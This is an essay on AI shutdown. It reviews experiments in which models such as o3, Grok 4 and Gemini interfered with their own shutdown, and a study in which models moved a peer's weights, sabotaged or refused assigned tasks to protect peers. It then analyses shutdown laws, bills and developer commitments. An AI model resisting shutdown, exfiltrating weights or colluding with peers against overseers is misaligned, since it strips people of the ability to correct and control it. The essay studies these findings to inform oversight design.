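Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Arbel and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Palisade then changed the wording in ways that might reveal what the models treat as themselves.

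o3 interfered less often when Palisade told it to allow "the machine" to be shut down than when Palisade used the word "yourself". The other models Palisade tested didn't show this effect. In another version, Palisade told each model that the computer held its only copy and that it would never run again. This increased interference in all the models that had already interfered, although the effect was smaller. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies.

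That inference may be right, but in the warning about the only copy, Palisade told the model both that no other copy existed and that it would never run again. The second claim could affect a model's behavior even if only its own run mattered to it. Palisade could separate the two effects by testing four versions of the warning, with and without other copies and with and without a later restart. If copies matter to the model, it should resist less when others exist, even when its own run will never restart. The change to "the machine" is also ambiguous, because o3 might distinguish itself from the machine or the new wording might just be clearer.

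In a larger study of 13 models, which Thorstad summarises, Palisade found that three (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade added that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 resisted in 2% of runs. Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from one task that involved no serious harm, especially as most of the resistance that remained after the first instruction came from a single model. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates can't be applied to today's systems.

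Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a stricter measure, which counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| What the researchers told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| The next request will cause a shutdown | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that it should comply | 84% |
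| Shutdown takes priority over the maths task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each version with clear priorities. If survival had been Gemini's main goal, the threat of being wiped should have made some difference. But a perfect score doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that failed in 0.3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 in a row. At that failure rate, about 30 of M's 10,000 instances would not comply immediately.

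In interviews, models sometimes express more concern about their own end. Tessera and Janus summarise 630 interviews with 14 Claude models, conducted by three other AI models. Concern about the end of the current conversation rose sharply with the Claude 4 models and eased with version 4.6. Aversion to deprecation was strong when the subject came up, but varied considerably with the interviewer. Claude Sonnet 3.6 showed the most aversion, although it had been generally neutral when Anthropic interviewed it. Tessera and Janus take this as a sign that its neutrality depended on how Anthropic asked. But their own interviewers might equally have drawn out an aversion that the model wouldn't otherwise have expressed, so the interviews are weak evidence about which unit a model cares about.

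### When one model can protect another

A 2026 study by researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would also protect other models from shutdown. The researchers gave seven models jobs at a fictional company, as Kahn (2026) describes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. Each had to assess another model's work or manage the server that held the other model's weights. If it did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. Nobody asked the models to prevent this, and the prompts didn't stress the importance of the task.

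All seven models protected their peers at significant rates. Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted more openly, refusing tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. The models gave some protection even to peers that had been uncooperative.

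Models also treated their own shutdown differently when they knew of a peer. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its shutdown in an average of 31% of trials when it knew of a peer and in 1% when it didn't. In one case, according to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would lose a partner if it shut down. This matters for a mass shutdown because M's instances might learn that many others are about to stop. A company that had tested M only one instance at a time could have underestimated how often it would interfere.

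These rates come from invented scenarios and may not be stable. Other researchers repeated parts of the study and confirmed that models protect their peers, but their results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When they replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired, the four models they tested protected the human about as much as the AI, which makes it less likely that models are especially loyal to other AIs.

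The results don't show that a model regards its peer as part of itself, either. People protect colleagues without thinking of them as part of themselves. To test for a shared identity, researchers could compare how a model treats peers that share its weights and peers that don't, keeping their working history the same.

### Self-concern, task completion or imitation

Google DeepMind attributes the resistance in its experiment to the goal of finishing the task. When Gemini didn't comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish the maths problems or at least save its progress. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini always complied when the researchers asked for the shutdown after the task was done.

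A reader replied that this is no reason to relax, because staying on is useful for almost any task, which is why researchers have long expected AI systems to resist shutdown. On this view, the model's reasoning took into account that staying on would help with its task, but a clear instruction outweighed this. Instructions might not cover every case, and longer training on difficult tasks could give this reasoning more influence over what the model does. A member of the DeepMind team answered that finishing one assigned task is different from a general habit of self-preservation, and that this experiment provides little evidence for the latter.

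If the model's motive is to complete its task, it isn't trying to preserve its instance or its weights for their own sake. It should be equally willing to let a completely different model finish the work. The peer study is harder to explain this way, because the models did their assigned jobs badly, or refused them, to protect a peer.

Models may also be imitating their training text, in which people and fictional machines try to survive and save their friends. Fortune (2026) quotes the peer study's researchers as suggesting a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". Kahn adds role-playing as a possible explanation. In DeepMind's experiment, Gemini considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply. There were fewer failures after advance notice, and it considered this in 89% of them.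 It may have treated the situation as a puzzle to solve.

Dawn Song, who led the peer study, told Kahn that the practical implications are the same whatever the cause. This is true of the immediate danger, because an imitation of self-preservation can also keep a system running. But an overseer who wants to reduce the resistance needs to know the cause, since each one predicts a different response to reassurance:

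| Cause of the resistance | After a promise that another model will finish the task | After a promise to store the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to complete the task | Falls | Stays the same |
| Concern for this run | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Concern for the weights | Stays the same | Falls |
| Imitation | Depends on how the new scene resembles familiar stories | Depends on the same thing |

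Researchers could make these comparisons with the existing maths task. They would need to use many wordings, because small changes in wording had large effects in the earlier tests. They would also have to hide signs that the task is a test as well as they could.

### Choosing a unit without settling identity

Overseers may not need to know what the agent is. A car maker can recall every car with a faulty brake without deciding whether a repaired car is still the same car. If a fault in M's weights helps people write malware, the company can stop everything that has the fault, whether that counts as one agent, 10,000 agents or none.

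This objection also undermines the first premise. A shutdown is sometimes necessary even when no agent has a bad goal. The purchasing agent with the wrong number was trying to do what its user wanted, and the three instances that sabotaged one another were each following orders. Stopping everything that shares a goal can also stop far too many agents, because thousands of harmless ones may have been told to maximise a company's profit.

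Defenders of the identity argument can accept all this and reply that overseers still have to predict how a system will respond to being stopped, and that its incentives depend on what it treats as its own survival. Suppose an instance of M can always resist successfully but loses 5 units of value by doing so. It values its current run at 2 and the survival of M's weights at 20. It will let the company end its run, because it would lose 5 to save only 2. But it will resist the deletion of every copy, because it would otherwise lose both the run and the weights, which it values at 22 together.

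The company might therefore promise to keep one copy. If the instance believes this promise with probability *q*, it expects to lose

2 + 20(1 − *q*)

and it will accept the shutdown once *q* is above 0.85. Now reverse the two values, so that the run is worth 20 and the weights are worth 2. The promise is then almost useless, because the instance loses at least 20 even if it trusts the company completely. It would resist the end of an ordinary conversation. Arbel and colleagues make the same point about Anthropic's promise to preserve weights, which can make a model more willing to shut down only if the thing in storage shares the model's goals.

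The reply is convincing, but only about how to carry out a shutdown. M's fault remains in the same places whether its instances care about their runs, their weights or nothing, and an operator who can stop the replicas directly doesn't need M's cooperation. Incentives matter more where AI systems can influence the process, for example because they run the servers, report which instances are still active or assess whether another model is safe to keep.

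M's company should therefore choose which unit to shut down based on what caused the harm, then check its plan against several ideas of what M might protect, as Kulveit advises. A plan that relies on a promise to store the weights could fail if the instances care about their runs, or about a task that nobody will finish. A plan in which M's instances report on one another could fail if they protect their peers, even if each would accept its own shutdown. The company could avoid both problems by using its own server records to count the replicas and stopping them directly.

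## What laws and company commitments promise to shut down

If a government ordered M's company to shut M down, the company would have to work out from the order and the law behind it whether the shutdown covered only its own replicas or also its stored files, its partners' services and the 40 fine-tunes. American lawmakers have proposed several shutdown laws since 2024, the European Union has rules on withdrawing and recalling AI systems, and developers have made voluntary commitments. The most detailed definition of a shutdown comes from a California bill that never became law.

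### California's "full shutdown"

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to have the means for a prompt "full shutdown" before they began training. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in September 2024. In the text preserved as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a full shutdown means that all of these stop operating:

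- the training of a "covered model";
- a covered model that the developer controls;
- all "covered model derivatives" that the developer controls.

A model was covered if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. In the earlier example, M took only 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so here we assume it took 3 × 10²⁶ and cost $200 million.

The bill used "derivative" more broadly than usual. The term would have covered both unmodified copies of M and copies combined with other software, so the company couldn't have kept its app running by arguing that the app used only a copy. But the bill required these models only to stop operating, and a file in storage isn't operating. The company could have kept all six stored files and loaded M again later, so a "full shutdown" could have been temporary.

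The bill didn't define "controlled". The company clearly controls the replicas in its own data centres and not the 100,000 downloads, but it's less clear whether it controls the replicas run by its two cloud partners. Developers can't enter the accounts where Amazon Bedrock runs their models, though a contract might entitle them to have a model removed. If control means technical access, two of M's three services could have continued through a full shutdown. If a contractual right is enough, all three would have had to stop.

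The clause on fine-tunes has a similar problem. It covers a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. If each of the 40 fine-tunes cost 0.03% as much as M, or about $60,000, then on a literal reading none of them is a derivative under this clause. The drafters probably meant the $10 million to apply to the upper limit on operations, since a fine-tune above that limit would have been a covered model in its own right. Even so, a company that wanted to keep the 40 running could have argued that the clause didn't cover them.

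Each developer would have had to describe in a safety protocol when it would carry out a full shutdown, taking into account possible disruption to critical infrastructure. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked every year whether the developer complied with the law. The auditor could have confirmed that the company had a working switch, but after a real shutdown someone would still have had to check that the shutdown had reached every replica.

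### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on July 23, 2026. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days to issue a rule requiring certain companies to be able to do four things:

1. stop "inference", which means running the trained model;
2. end users' access;
3. suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
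4. "shut down" the technology.

Stopping inference would end all of M's instances on the company's machines, including those its own engineers use. Ending users' access would close a deployment but leave internal use possible. Suspending an account might affect only one customer's agents. The bill doesn't define the fourth action.

Courts usually assume that each item in a legal list adds something the others don't, so "shut down" should mean more than stopping inference. It might include stopping M's training, or a ban on loading M again. It can't mean deletion, at least after a government order, because the company must then preserve the weights and the telemetry (automatic records of what the system did). Elsewhere the bill lists "suspending" and "shutting down" as separate steps, which suggests that a shutdown should be harder to reverse. But the company would still have the weights after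 either step, so the difference would have to be who may allow a restart. The bill sets no end date for an order and, apart from the company's own appeals, has no procedure for lifting one.

The Secretary would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system, but would have up to 180 days to do so. Companies could therefore be required to have the switch for three months before they saw the government's advice on how the switch should work.

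#### Whose copies the bill covers

A company falls under the bill if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It runs an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, or a product containing one.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, an API or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

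Suppose M earned its developer $900 million last year, the first cloud partner $600 million and the second $100 million. The developer and the first partner would each need a shutdown switch, but the second partner would not. An order to the developer would stop the second partner's replicas only if the developer could make that partner shut them down.

The revenue condition also delays coverage of new models. A model that goes on sale in June has no revenue from the previous year, so if "technology" means that one model, its developer would not be covered until the following January at the earliest. If the term means a whole product line, such as all the Claude models, the developer might be covered from the day the model goes on sale.

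In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu accepted that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, because people can change them however they like after downloading them. He didn't rule out adding them to an alert system later. Lieu is right about copies on private machines, but the definitions don't exempt a company that sells access to an open-weight model and earns enough from it. M's developer would still need a switch for its own replicas after releasing the weights. When updating the definitions each year, the Secretary must also consider how companies make weights available, so a later rule might go further.

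#### How the government would check

The bill has stronger checks than SB 1047 had. After an order, the company must confirm that it has complied, and the Secretary must then verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. A company that breaks the rules on emergency orders could have to pay up to $20 million a day.

However, a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If the company's control program missed ten of the 200 replicas, 500 instances could keep running, and the company might owe nothing if it fixed the program within 30 days of noticing. That deadline is reasonable for a late report but far too long when a model is attacking a power grid.

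#### Whether it fits the incidents behind it

The sponsors presented the bill as a response to the breach at Hugging Face and the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It isn't clear that the new power would have been available in either case.

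The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- A person or system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
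- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The government could argue that once the agents entered another company's servers, the test was no longer in the "controlled environment" that the definition of red-teaming requires. But "other structured testing" has no such requirement, so OpenAI would have had a good defence.

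Fable 5 fits even less well. It wrote code to exploit a vulnerability because researchers asked it to, and nobody died. It had also been on sale for only three days when the order arrived, so it had earned nothing in 2025. The government would still have needed the export law unless it could stretch "loss of control" to cover users who get past a model's safeguards. The Secretary could change the definitions of covered companies and technologies by rule, which might solve the revenue problem, but could not change the definition of a covered incident.

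In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins in January.

### Other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it by objecting, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A day earlier, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that some senators in both parties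 expected no AI bill to advance.

Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. That depends on whether the duty applies to the model or to every product that contains one. If it applies to the model, the developer of M needs a switch, and a doctor whose software uses M loses that software when the developer shuts M down. If it applies to every product, the maker of the doctor's software needs a switch too. This would be more expensive, but it would let the software maker stop one faulty product and leave M running for everyone else.

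*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also cites Senate bill S. 5417 and a House bill from Representative Thomas Kean as proposals to require kill switches.

On September 18, 2026, California Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, issued an executive order asking for recommendations on independent oversight and a kill switch. Five days later he named four experts to advise on them, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), the state is considering whether to require companies to develop an emergency shutoff for frontier models and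 whether to place independent reviewers inside the companies. The announcement doesn't define "shutoff," but reviewers could help apply whatever definition the state chooses, because a reviewer inside M's company could compare the company's list of replicas with what its machines are actually running.

If California and Congress chose different definitions, the same company might have to meet both. According to Broadband Breakfast, a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Shutdown isn't on that list. Lieu would let states keep stricter rules than the federal ones, so a company could have to build its shutdown switch for the state with the broadest definition.

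### Stop, withdrawal and recall in the EU

The EU's AI Act takes much of its vocabulary from product safety law. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as one that sorts job applications, must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. These people usually work for the organisation that uses the system. If a bank and a hospital both used high-risk products built on M, pressing the hospital's button would not stop the bank's product.

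The Act also defines "withdrawal" and "recall". A withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It keeps the system from new customers, but those who already have it may be able to keep using it. A recall is aimed at existing users, and is meant to return the system to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Returning a product makes sense for a medical scanner with AI inside, but someone who sends back a file can still have a copy.

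A recall concerns systems that "deployers" have received, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A recall would therefore not cover a hobbyist running M on a home computer. The definition of a recall also depends on what a measure aims to do, so if M's company asked all 100,000 downloaders to disable their copies and 100 refused, it could still have carried out a recall in the legal sense.

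For general-purpose models, Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall "the model". A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so the Commission would have to work out what it means to recall a model. If a model is available only through an API, closing the API disables it for everybody outside the company. Once the weights have been released, the request could cover every downloaded copy, and no provider could fully comply.

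### What developers have promised

Developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will handle dangerous abilities in their models. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave different last resorts for two problems. If Anthropic couldn't make a model safe enough to offer, it would withdraw the model, replace it with a less capable one and possibly bring back the original when the safeguards were ready. If it couldn't protect the model's weights well enough, it would delete them.

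Anthropic has since rewritten that policy. While the deletion clause was in force, it was hard to reconcile with the company's November 2025 promise to preserve the weights of released models. Anyone who read only one of the two documents would have misunderstood what Anthropic would do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 instead required OpenAI to halt further development if a model reached the highest level of dangerous ability before the company had specified adequate safeguards. That would stop training, but would not by itself close a service or erase a checkpoint. OpenAI's later rule for the most serious alerts is to pause "the relevant activity", but it doesn't specify what that includes.

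The main texts compare as follows:

| Text | What has to stop | Whose copies | Can it restart? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training, the model and its derivatives | Those the developer controls | Yes, from stored weights | An outside auditor, once a year |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | Inference, user access or certain accounts, or whatever "shut down" means | Those of the covered company that receives the order | Yes, because the company must preserve the weights | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
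| EU stop button | One organisation's use of a high-risk system | That organisation's | Yes | The person who presses it; authorities can check the design |
| EU withdrawal | New supply | Those still in the supply chain | Yes | National authorities, or the Commission for general-purpose models |
| EU recall | Existing use | Those of professional users | Usually | The same authorities |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy, unsafe deployment | The service | Those that serve customers | Yes | Mainly Anthropic |
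| Anthropic's 2024 policy, unprotected weights | Storage as well as use | Anthropic's | Only by training the model again | Mainly Anthropic |
| OpenAI's rule for serious alerts | "The relevant activity" | OpenAI's | Yes | OpenAI |

Only Anthropic's former clause on unprotected weights clearly required deletion. None of these laws or bills requires a company to erase a dangerous model. That may well be the right policy, since investigators need the weights, but "kill switch" is a misleading name for it because people who hear that a law lets the government "kill" a model may think the model will be erased.

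### Who is able to carry out a stop

A law can require a stop only from somebody who is able to make it happen. Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by "intervention level", from the chips and buildings that run an AI system to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and may have no other connection with the model. Applied to M, the levels give a different set of people for each unit:

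| Unit | How someone could stop it | Who could do so |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | End its session, or block the network address it uses | The company serving the run, or a network operator |
| All concurrent instances | Clear the replicas, or disconnect their chips | M's company and its partners, or the owners of the data centres |
| A deployment | Close the app or API | The company that offers it |
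| All copies of the weights | Erase the files and clear the loaded copies | Every holder, including each downloader |
| All derivatives | Stop each one and erase its weights | The firms and individuals who made or host them |

Most levels offer both narrow and broad measures. A network operator can block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data-centre owner can disconnect one chip or the whole building. The broad measures are imprecise because hardware doesn't correspond neatly to any unit of shutdown. Suppose 80 of M's 200 replicas are in one data centre. Cutting its power interrupts 4,000 instances and shuts down everything else in the building, but the interrupted conversations can continue on the other 120 replicas if there is room.

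Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to find out where an incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to verify the result. These questions are easy to answer when a criminal uses M through an ordinary account, because M's company can close the account or block the criminal's harness, the program that turns the model's replies into actions. They are harder to answer when an agent has escaped onto other people's machines, and several owners may have to act together to stop it.

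The AI Kill Switch Act handles the first case much better than the second. It lets the Secretary give orders to the covered company involved in the incident. If an agent copied M's weights to a rented server, the copy would keep running even if M's company closed all its own services. The server's owner could disconnect it, but the bill gives the Secretary no power to order this unless the owner is also a covered company involved in the incident. Small hosting firms are common, and nearly all of them would be below the $500 million threshold.

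Kill switches are standard in refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when conditions become dangerous. The comparison is fair for a single data centre. It is weaker for an AI system that runs as many copies, because its operators may not know where every copy is, and the system could be copied to another country during a shutdown.

### Whether a law should define "shut down"

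Lawmakers who leave "shutdown" undefined can argue that they can't predict the next emergency. If Congress had defined a shutdown in 2025 as closing a public service, an order would not have covered the model most responsible for the Hugging Face breach, a research model that OpenAI had never released. A more technical definition could also become outdated. One that referred to stored weights would not cover a training run whose newest weights exist only in running replicas. The CSET guide's point that different incidents need different switches supports this argument, since an official can't choose the right switch before the incident happens.

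The AI Kill Switch Act also limits how the Secretary can use the undefined term. An order must be proportionate to the incident. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order and 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

Critics answer that a company has to build its switch long before anyone presses it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would use these switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The question of what to shut off affects engineers first, because they can test whether a program clears 200 replicas in ten minutes, but not whether M is "shut down" if nobody has told them what that includes.

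A company that read an order too narrowly could also face large penalties. Asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If M's company made this mistake, waited the full 48 hours before asking and then lost, seven days would have passed and it could face penalties of up to $140 million. A cautious company would avoid this by stopping far more than necessary, much as Anthropic cut off every user in June 2026 when the order applied only to foreigners. In other cases the company would gain from a narrow reading. It could close M's public services, keep M running for its own researchers and report that it had complied, and an inspector would have no definition to use to prove it wrong.

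An undefined term also lets officials go too far. A Secretary could decide that shutting M down requires shutting down all 40 fine-tunes, though ten of them have no known fault, or that it requires stopping safety research on M. The company could challenge this in court, but the hospital that uses one of the ten would lose its service in the meantime.

The argument for flexibility is strong, but it supports giving the Secretary a broad choice of orders more than it supports leaving those orders vague. The Secretary could wait until an emergency to choose what to stop, then state in the order which runs, services and copies it covers and who may approve a restart. The bill already allows this, because an order can require any of the four actions. The first three are fairly clear, and the Secretary could define the fourth in the rule due within 90 days and revise the definition every year.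 Companies could then rehearse each kind of stop.

### One promise in five versions

A developer that writes its own promise has time to be precise. Suppose M's company has told the public: "We will shut model M down if it proves dangerous." It could mean any of the following:

| Unit | The promise, rewritten | Before the company releases the weights | After the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | "We will end any dangerous run of M and the subagents it started, and cancel their access." | It can keep this on its own and its partners' machines | It can keep this only on those machines |
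| All concurrent instances | "We will end every run of M, including our own internal ones." | It can keep this with its partners' help | It can't keep this |
| A deployment | "We will close our service for M and have our two partners close theirs." | It can keep this with its partners' help | It can keep this, but other people may open new services |
| All copies of the weights | "We will erase every copy of M, including backups and checkpoints." | It can keep this if nobody has stolen a copy, but can hardly prove it | It can't keep this |
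| All derivatives | "We will stop every model made from M's weights or outputs." | It can keep this for the 40 hosted fine-tunes, but not for distilled models it doesn't know about | It can't keep this |

The company should agree on terms with its partners before making any of these promises publicly. A contract could require each partner to clear its replicas within an hour and send proof. Some companies that buy AI services already ask their suppliers for clauses resembling a kill switch, according to an interview in TechTarget.

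The second promise is useful only together with the third, which prevents new runs. Keeping the fourth promise could become illegal if Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, since a company under an emergency order would have to preserve the weights. M's company could avoid this conflict by promising to erase M "unless the law requires us to keep it".

None of the five versions mentions training. The company could end every run of M, close all three services and still let a training run continue from M's last checkpoint. A few weeks later it might have a successor with the same fault. The definition in SB 1047 covers this case by listing training first. The company could add a promise to stop any training that starts from M's weights.

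It would also have to explain what "proves dangerous" means and who decides. The bills offer some thresholds, but several apply only after a disaster. SB 1047 counted $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks as a "critical harm", and the AI Kill Switch Act counts ten deaths. A developer could promise to act sooner, closing its services if M helps testers complete a specified cyberattack, and it could name an outside expert who can also make that decision.

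If the company plans to release the weights, it could limit the promise to what it will still control: "We will stop every run of M, and of every model made from M, on machines that we or our partners control." It can still keep this promise after the release, but the promise will achieve much less. Before the release, it covers all 10,000 running instances of M. If downloaders later run another 30,000, it covers only a quarter of the 40,000 instances. The company should tell the public about this reduced coverage when it announces the release, because by the time M proves dangerous it will be too late to choose a stronger promise.
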